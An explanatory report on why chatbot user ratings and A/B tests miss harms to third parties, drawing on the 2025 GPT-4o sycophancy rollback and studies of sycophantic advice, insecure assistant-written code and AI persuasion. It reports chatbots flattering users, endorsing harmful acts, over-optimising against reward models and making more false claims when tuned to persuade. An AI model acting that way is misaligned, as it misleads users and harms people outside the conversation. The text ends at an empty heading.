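# Harms to third parties that chatbot user ratings do not record

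## What a chatbot user's rating records and whom it leaves out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written requests with text or computer code. A large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, produces the answers. To find out what users think, the companies that run chatbots record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns such as whether a user comes back the next day. These records make up the user feedback signal, which companies use to train their models and to decide which version to release.

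A chatbot's answer can affect people who never see the conversation. For example, a programmer asks for a login page, and an online shop's customers use it. A lawyer asks for precedents, and a judge reads a citation to a nonexistent case. A third party is anyone the chatbot's output affects other than the user and the company that runs the chatbot. The user rates the answer before most harms to third parties appear, and does not suffer them.

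This matters most when a company changes its model. A regression is a decline in a model's behaviour, on some measure, after an update or new release. The same update can raise user approval and make the code the model writes for users less secure, and a company that looks only at approval will call it an improvement.

### How companies use ratings

OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest public description of the process. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, starts with a model that has already learned from general text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Different signals measure correctness, safety, and whether users like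 the answer.

Real users can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so companies build a second model to predict their ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one trained on the "Love" reaction, which users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can leave by holding a finger on an answer. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user left a Love. This predictor was used alongside two other reward models, one for the preferences of expert annotators and a safety model that penalised harmful completions. Training can therefore take third parties' interests into account, but it does so through the safety model, and only for the harms that its builders taught it to recognise.

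Companies use ratings again when a version is nearly ready. In an A/B test, the company gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares their feedback and usage. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each arm of the test typically received 10% of traffic for one week. Meta compared how regularly users engaged (breadth) and how much the active ones did (depth). For training, the team tried several user reactions and kept only thumbs-up and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. It found such data noisy and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators.

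Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch beat the baseline on both measures. The exception was version 12. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, which is unusually high, but on internal prompts the figure was 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained too hard against its reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. An A/B test can therefore catch regressions in what it measures, but if version 12 had instead made users less kind to their friends, these numbers would not necessarily have changed.

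Companies do not rely on ratings alone. OpenAI also ran fixed sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety evaluations that could stop a launch. The safety evaluations could in principle cover harm to third parties, but in spring 2025 they focused on direct harm by a malicious user. The company used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception more to track progress than to block a release. The programmer with the insecure login page has no malice, so neither the ratings nor the blocking tests were likely to catch that case.

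### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The changes included an additional reward signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI later judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and in this case the model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

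Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. Engineers had built many candidate versions of ChatGPT, and one that staff came to call HH stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought that something was off, because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. The two accounts differ slightly on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, while OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and worried more about tone and style, though some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had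 no launch test for sycophancy, and it chose to rely on good numbers from users over the impressions of a few experts.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight.

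The known harms of this update fell mainly on users, who noticed the flattery within days, found it absurd and complained about it in public. That made the problem easy to detect, but the quick rollback did not fully solve it. The version that OpenAI restored was itself too flattering, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less conceded at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. That count covers ChatGPT in general, not just the few days of HH. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so some harm to users went on for months.

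People outside the conversation cannot rate the chatbot's responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, analysed ChatGPT's feedback buttons and noted that a person has to prompt the chatbot before the interface will accept feedback. A third party may not know that a chatbot was involved. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide before he took his own life in April 2025, filed a lawsuit that August.

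### The argument in symbols

Call the user's benefit from an answer u, and the cost that it lays on third parties c. The value of the answer to everyone is then

v = u − c

Some part of c may have come back to the user by the time of the rating, or may be visible and trouble the user's conscience. Write f for the fraction of c that the user takes into account in this way, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. A simple model of the rating r is

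r = a + b(u − f·c) + noise

where a and b are constants, b is above zero, and the noise covers mood, misclicks and whatever else has nothing to do with u or c. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. For ratings and third-party costs it comes to

Cov(r, c) = b·[Cov(u, c) − f·Var(c)]

where Var(c) is how much the cost varies from answer to answer. If f is zero and c is independent of u, ratings and harm are independent too, and no quantity of ratings will reveal anything about the harm. A rating carries information about c only if c is correlated with u, or if some of c reaches the user before the rating is given.

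A user's rating can protect third parties when the same fault affects both. Code that crashes annoys the programmer and the customers, so the programmer's thumbs-down protects them all. Feedback is very valuable for faults that a user can see. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models repaired faulty answers with and without external feedback, using 2,000 answers with planted faults and 1,000 from more natural data. Feedback raised the share of faults fixed by 9 to 35 percentage points. The small model gained most, going from 42.7% to 77.9% on the planted faults.

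The correlation can also run the wrong way, when what pleases the user hurts somebody else. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude called absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote messages that users then sent to partners and relatives. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at above-baseline rates. The study concerns users' autonomy and does not measure what happened to the other people involved. Severe cases were also rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand for even the most common type. Myra Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring c, in experiments on sycophancy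 that recorded both users' approval and their willingness to mend a quarrel.

An A/B test compares average ratings between versions. Suppose an update changes the average benefit to users by Δu and the average harm to third parties by Δc. In the model, ratings then change by b(Δu − f·Δc), but value changes by Δu − Δc. Whenever Δu lies between f·Δc and Δc, the update wins the A/B test and leaves people as a whole worse off. If f is near zero, this includes nearly every update that benefits users by less than it harms others.

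The same gap appears in training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on the pooled choices of many raters has the same average effect as a lottery that, for each question, draws one rater at random and does what that rater would choose. The result holds if people's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and the training questions resemble those in use. Someone outside the pool is never drawn, so their losses count only as far as the raters care about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for adding up preferences, and the result is not society's preferences.

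Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to maximise total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary pooled training left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The floor protected them but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. But the method needs the preferences of everyone it protects, and all 2,387 were raters, so a designer who wanted to protect the shop's customers would first have to find them and ask for their preferences.

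### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, version A of a chatbot gets a thumbs-up on 80% of its answers and version B on 84%. Version A harms someone outside the conversation in 1 answer out of 500, and version B in 1 out of 250. If each harmful answer hurts one person, then over 100,000 answers version A harms 200 people and version B harms 400. Version B still wins the A/B test because it earns 4,000 more approvals.

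The assumption most favorable to ratings is that every user whose answer hurt somebody learns of it at once and takes back a thumbs-up. Version A then falls to 79.8% and version B to 83.6%, so B still wins by 3.8 points. Harm this rare barely changes an average, even when users know about it. Users can also choose only thumbs up or thumbs down, so they cannot record that one harm mattered more than fifty pleasant answers. The formula above, in which the rating falls in proportion to the harm, therefore overstates how well the real button records it.

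B brings 4,000 extra approvals and 200 extra victims, or 20 extra approvals for each extra victim. B is therefore worse if a victim loses more than 20 times what one additional satisfied user gains. An emptied bank account is easily that large a loss, but a minute's irritation probably is not. The A/B test does not measure how much victims lose.

### Four cases

Four kinds of harm fit this pattern and have left enough evidence to study. The first is code with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The second is the fabricated reference, a citation to a paper, case or book that does not exist. The third is persuasive text that a user sends to other people. The fourth is academic work that a student hands in without having learned what the work is meant to show. The time spans in the table are rough judgements based on how each harm comes to light, not measurements.

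| Case | Who is hurt | Does the user find out? | After how long | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | People who use the finished software; its owner, if that is not the user | Only if an attacker, a customer or a security check finds the flaw | Months or years, often never | Code repositories, vulnerability databases, breach notices |
| Fabricated references | Readers, judges, opposing parties, later researchers | Often, once somebody looks the reference up | Weeks in a court case, up to years for a published paper | The document itself, court orders, corrections |
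| Persuasive text | The people who read it and act on it | Rarely, since a persuaded reader looks like success | Usually never | Sent messages and platform logs, almost nothing in public |
| Work without learning | Employers, clients and patients who rely on the qualification; the student too | Yes, if an exam without the chatbot follows | Weeks or months, years if the gap first shows at work | Exam marks, and little after graduation |

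### Whether the cost comes back to the user

Users have some concern for other people, and many eventually face consequences themselves. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations, a programmer can lose a job over a breach, and a student can fail the exam. In the notation above, concern and punishment both raise f above zero, but by how much remains to be determined.

A user's concern for other people can affect a rating only if the user can see the harm when rating. Someone who asks for a spiteful message about a colleague can see what it will do, and may decline to rate it highly even if it is well written. But a user who can't judge whether code is secure won't see the harm that a security flaw could do to others, so concern for them won't affect the rating.

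There is also some evidence on what users have in mind. Of the 526 ChatGPT users Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, 152 had sent written comments through the interface. Their most common motive was contributing to AI development, and the least common of the listed motives was social or ethical concern about the output. I would not rely heavily on this survey, because the sample was young, mostly male and made up of early adopters, and it did not record the motives of people who only clicked thumbs up or down. Public complaints look broadly similar. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted some 53,000 Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots by type of risk. Unreliable answers came up most often, and users described the more common risks as direct harm to themselves.

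Punishment for harming someone else comes too late to affect the user's rating. Users rate a response within seconds or minutes, and Meta read its A/B tests after a week, but a breach or a court order takes far longer. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's users could not change a rating after sending it, even if they learned something new. Punishment also reflects only part of the harm, because the lawyer pays a fine but the client may lose the case.

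The objection has force for people who use a chatbot repeatedly. A lawyer who has been caught citing an invented case will check the next citation and give a lower rating if it is invented too, and that rating carries information about c. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would also help, because a longer window gives more of the harm time to come back to the user. It should help most with fabricated references, which are often discovered, and fairly quickly. It will do little for insecure code that nobody attacks for two years, and next to nothing for persuasive text, because the sender may never hear from the person misled.

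*GTAlign* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between users' satisfaction ratings and "social welfare", which combines the utility of the user with that of the language model. This measure excludes third parties, so the correlation does not show whether satisfaction ratings reflect harms to them.

Ratings from the people who receive a chatbot's messages would be a weak check on harm from persuasion, since a person won over by a misleading message is likely to approve of it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained two small open models on feedback from simulated audiences, in tasks that included election campaigning and social media posts. Audience approval mostly rose, but the researchers had to build separate probes to find out whether harmful behaviour had risen too.

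Bystanders can judge a social media post more easily than a chatbot's answer. *Audited Auctions* (2026) estimates the harm that a post does to others from Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, and from other users' ratings of those notes. The method counts the ratings that support "not misleading" and subtracts those that support "misleading". Its inventors call this model of harm crude. The method is possible only because the post is public and strangers can see it beside the correction. A chatbot's answer appears on one user's screen and reaches third parties later, inside a program, a court filing or a letter, usually with no sign of which chatbot wrote it.

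## Experiments that recorded both the user's approval and the effect on someone else

In an experiment, researchers can record effects on other people that a company can't see in its user ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants dealt with a conflict using a chatbot's advice, then reported what they thought of the chatbot and what they intended to do about the other person.

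### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers first tested 11 models: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral whose trained parameters anyone can download. A language model judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The action endorsement rate is the share of affirming answers among those that took a clear position.

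On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often on average. This probably means 48 percentage points, or about 87% for the models, because the paper marks each model's difference from the human 39%. If the 48% is instead relative to the human rate, the models endorsed the action about 58% of the time.

Two other sets of questions involve harm more directly. One has 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the poster had lost the vote, so the human endorsement rate is 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The other set has 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed the act in 47%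 of these cases.

In July 2026 Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the paper, and a reply. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes both at length. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link, but he doubted the human standard they used for comparison, because highly rated online comments may not resemble how people talk to someone they know, and humans flatter each other too. He also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

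Cheng and colleagues replied that people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and neutral outsider, so no single human baseline can be right. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict for their comparison because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues conceded that it is still unknown whether close friends would side with the user as often as chatbots do. Meng's objection weakens the comparison between chatbots and humans but not the experiments, which compare one kind of chatbot answer with another.

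### Three experiments on quarrels

The three experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance. The first public version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, includes only two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The researchers had adapted these from Reddit posts where readers had voted against the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a sycophantic reply, which affirmed what they had done, or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions on seven-point scales. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like,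 and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot over eight turns. Half got a sycophantic model that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half got a model that did not take their side.

The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply in points on these scales, with the percentage change in brackets where the paper reports one for each experiment.

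| Measure | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 (+62%) | +1.55 (+43%) | +1.03 (+25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−28%) | −1.04 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
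| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every measure of approval went up, and willingness to make things right with the other person went down. Quality ratings rose by roughly 9 to 15%, and intention to return rose by about 13%. The effects on conviction and repair were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to real use. The 95% confidence interval for repair in that setting runs from −0.75 to −0.22, which excludes zero but is consistent with a fairly small effect.

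In their letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, against 75% of the others. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, meaning they had not planned it as a main test. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. That may explain why participants did not give the chatbot lower ratings for its effect on the other person, since someone who has just become surer of being right is unlikely to see a missing apology as a harm. In the notation of the previous section, the reply itself may lower f, the share of the harm that the user takes into account.

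Users' approval also changed when the effect on the other person did not. Participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for trust in its integrity when they thought a human had written it, but it changed their judgment of the quarrel by the same amount either way. A later experiment with 2,800 participants, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), put different banners above a sycophantic chat about a real dispute. One identified the chatbot as an AI, one warned that it was sycophantic, and a third also described the social harms of sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. A company that added such a label and watched the ratings could easily mistake a change in ratings for a change in harm.

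### The other person in the quarrel

Cheng and colleagues collected no data from the other person in any of the conflicts. In the first two experiments that person was imaginary, and in the third nobody contacted them. The evidence of harm is what users said they intended to do, plus letters that some of them wrote for the researchers. Whether users said they would apologise may not match what they later did.

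It is also unclear how often an apology was due. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong, so a drop in willingness to repair is plausibly a loss to the other person. In the live chat, participants brought their own conflicts, and the researchers steered them towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes ones. Some of those participants were probably in the right. In their conflicts, an agreeable chatbot did not wrong the other person, and a disapproving one may have pushed the participant to apologise needlessly. The 10% drop is an average over participants who were in the right and those who were in the wrong, and the experiment cannot separate the two groups.

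The experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved, and no participants thought about their quarrel without a chatbot. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments therefore show that agreeing and disagreeing chatbots have different effects, but not whether users would have behaved better without a chatbot.

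In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten of 30 decision tasks from economics and neighbouring fields. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their choice. If chatbots push people further towards what they already wanted, the gap between those leaning one way and those leaning the other should widen.

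The gap between opposing sides narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot, even though that chatbot favoured arguments on the user's side. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not widen the gap compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to the chatbot's useful information outweighing its flattery. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

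Some of these tasks affect other people, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. But a narrower gap does not necessarily help recipients, because the gap also narrows if the chatbot makes mean players give more and generous players give less. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about c, the harm to others. The tasks also probably suit the chatbot better than quarrels do, because it can explain how a portfolio or a public goods game works but has heard only one side of a quarrel.

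The two papers' approval results seem to conflict, but the experiments compared different levels of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement at about the commercial level with disapproval, and users preferred agreement. In the economics experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann started at a typical commercial level and went far beyond it. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Both results are consistent with people liking agreement up to roughly the level that chatbots already offer. If so, ratings would not push companies towards ever more flattery, but a company that tried to make its chatbot more critical would get lower ratings. In the GPT-4o update, however, a more flattering candidate won the A/B test, which suggests that the level users like can be higher than the one in use.

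### Programmers and the security of their code

Harm to others is easier to study in code than in quarrels, because a researcher can check the finished program for security flaws that would expose its users. Approval is harder to measure, because these studies record whether the program works, how long it took, and whether the programmer believes it is secure, not thumbs-up ratings.

In a well-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with access to an assistant, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model, wrote less secure code than those without it and were more likely to overestimate its security. Programmers may therefore rate an assistant highly even when its code puts their customers at risk.

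Other experiments of that period did not find the same thing, including two summarised in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). Gustavo Sandoval and co-authors had 58 students program a shopping list in C, and those with a Codex model produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the rest. Owura Asare and co-authors studied 25 students and professionals and found that using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was associated with more secure code on the harder problem and made no difference on the easier one.

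Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own, hiring freelance and industry developers to build a small web application in which users register, log in, and store links to their websites. One group worked without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini, and one with the paid version. Two researchers checked each program for five common flaws, such as careless storage of passwords, and gave it a score from 0 to 5. Among the 159 developers in the final analysis, there was no significant difference in security between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience scored higher. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one in either direction.

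### The study in which nobody wrote secure code

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) looked at security interfaces, the ready-made components that programmers use for encryption, logins and similar work. These are easy to misuse. For example, a programmer can set up an encrypted connection but forget to check the server's identity, so an attacker can pose as the server and read everything.

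The researchers recruited 44 professional Java developers, each of whom did two tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server. The other, harder task was to write a program that got a Gmail user's permission to count their unread messages. The researchers varied the order and which task each developer did with Copilot, so that for each task 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not. All 44 knew that the researchers would assess security.

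| Outcome | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working program, secure connection | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time, secure connection | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Working program, Gmail access | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time, Gmail access | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Outdated or unspecified encryption standard | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Program accepts any server's certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
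| Fully secure program, either task | None | None |
| Developers who called their own solution insecure, secure connection | 3 | 1 |
| Developers who called their own solution insecure, Gmail access | 5 | 2 |

Copilot halved the time developers took on the easy task and doubled the number who finished the hard one, both benefits that a user would notice. It had no significant effect on security. No program for the first task checked that the server's name matched its certificate, and none for the second included the standard protection against an attacker who intercepts the login code. Few developers realised that their programs were insecure. Over the two tasks, eight people without Copilot did, and three with it. The difference is in the same direction as Perry's finding on overconfidence, but it is not statistically significant.

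Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot, and five more copied a phrase about a secure connection from the task description. One of the two asked Copilot for a security review after finishing the Gmail task, received sensible recommendations and did not act on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but Copilot's first answer contained all three of the mistakes the researchers were looking for in that task. When asked to double-check, it corrected one of them.

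When the researchers later added a general request for a security review to 38 saved conversations, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of the wrong encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks. It missed most of the flaws in the Gmail programs.

### Whether the assistant causes the insecurity

An assistant has made a program less secure only if the same programmer would have written a more secure one alone. Mousavi and colleagues found that programmers working without Copilot also wrote insecure programs, and concluded that Copilot added no security risk in their setting. A count of flaws in AI-written code therefore cannot show that the assistant is to blame without a comparison with unaided work.

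But this result is weaker evidence that Copilot is harmless than it may appear. If every program written without an assistant is insecure, an assistant can lower the share of insecure programs but cannot raise it. The same is true of any flaw that appeared in every program, such as the missing name check. The few flaws that did not appear in every program are more informative, and they were slightly rarer with Copilot. For example, two developers without it sent Gmail login data over an unencrypted connection, and nobody with it did. The numbers are too small to draw further conclusions.

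The harm to third parties also depends on how many insecure programs go into use. A program that does not work rarely reaches customers, so its flaws rarely hurt anyone. In the Gmail task, developers produced 10 working programs without Copilot and 20 with it, and all 30 were insecure. If all of them had gone into use, Copilot would have doubled the number of insecure programs without making any one of them less secure. Some of the developers who did not finish without Copilot would no doubt have done so with more time or a colleague's help, so the increase in a workplace would probably be less than double. An assistant can therefore increase the total harm to third parties by helping more developers finish, even if the quality of the code does not decline.

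These experiments also compare an assistant with no assistant, so they don't show whether an update made the assistant worse. A company releasing an update needs evidence that compares versions, such as security tests that researchers run without users on successive models.

### Engineers who know better

The researchers in the experiments above mostly told participants that security mattered. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, set no security requirements. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task of their choice with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the assistant made anything worse.

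None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, according to the paper's abstract and most of its text, although one passage gives the number who left it out as 12. The omission is striking because they had just discussed security in an interview, and many had said they did not fully trust AI with it. One task asked for a way for users to update their profiles. The assistant's program took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by typing in a different number. One engineer spotted this at once. Another found further risks by asking the assistant whether any remained. The other 12 caught no flaw that the task description had not pointed out, and several said they were satisfied with the result.

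One engineer added that he would not have been satisfied with the same output in his real job, so these sessions may not show how the engineers work when customers are involved. Fourteen people are also too few to estimate a rate. Still, the study gives reason to be cautious about assuming that concern for others will show up in ratings. These engineers cared about security and could name the common flaws, but most of them still accepted insecure code.

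### From the laboratory to real use

The experiments show that an answer can please the user while leaving someone else worse off, or at least more exposed. The percentages do not measure how common this is among ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues assigned about half their participants to a sycophantic answer, and for the imagined disputes they selected cases in which GPT-4o and Reddit readers disagreed. Mousavi and colleagues chose interfaces that programmers often misuse, to see whether Copilot would help. These choices were sensible for finding an effect, but they make it more frequent than it would be in a random sample of conversations. The models are also ageing. Copilot ran on GPT-4o in the Java study, and the 11 models in the Science paper included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards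 more sycophancy, which makes it less likely that the problem is growing, but they compared only the first replies to 60 standard messages.

Estimating the real harm from sycophancy in quarrels would require four numbers: how many people ask a chatbot about a conflict, how often they are at fault, how often the chatbot sides with them when they are, and how many then fail to make amends they would otherwise have made. The Science paper gives a rough figure for the third, for models of its time, and a hint about the fourth, based on what people say they will do. A company could estimate the first from its own conversations. The second and fourth require hearing from the other person in the conflict.

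## Experiments on people who receive persuasive text written with AI

Persuasion experiments collect data from the person being persuaded, because the main outcome is whether that person changed their mind. In most of the large experiments, that person chats with the model and could rate it like any other user, so they are not a third party. They would be a third party only if someone else used a chatbot to write to them and they never saw the chatbot. Experiments in which people chat with the model are still useful here, because they show what happens to the accuracy of a model's claims when somebody makes the model more persuasive.

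### Conversations with a model that tries to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

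Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The researchers then used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy varied a lot between models and tended to be lower where persuasion was higher.

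They also trained some open models to persuade, in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. In the other, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims slightly, by 2.2 points.

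The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. It was a widely used product, released about four weeks before the update that OpenAI had to withdraw for sycophancy. A sender who used it to win an argument would have noticed that it argued better, but would have had no reason to report the drop in accuracy even if they had noticed it.

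The most likely explanation is the number of claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People therefore received at least nine false claims instead of about two, but also at least fifteen true ones instead of no more than eight. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company might therefore be able to reduce the errors without making its model less persuasive, but it would first have to measure them.

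### Whether people notice false claims

A later study by the same group, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, again in the UK. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. Some of the human persuaders were world debating champions, and every group of human persuaders except the randomly chosen online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

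| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

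The advantage came from the amount of text. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants in this study chatted for a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone who receives a letter or post reads a single message. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how much AI help adds to a single letter.

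The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months after that experiment. A short-lived change of mind can still matter if the person votes or pays in the meantime.

Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with feeling that they had learned a lot, as strongly as true claims were. If the people being persuaded had rated the model, their ratings would probably not have revealed a drop in accuracy like the one in GPT-4o.

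The two designs can overlap outside the laboratory. Some political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. The voter takes part in the conversation, but the campaign chooses the bot and decides whether to keep using it. The voter has little more influence over the model than the reader of an AI-written letter does, and may be no better at spotting its errors.

### Opinions written with AI

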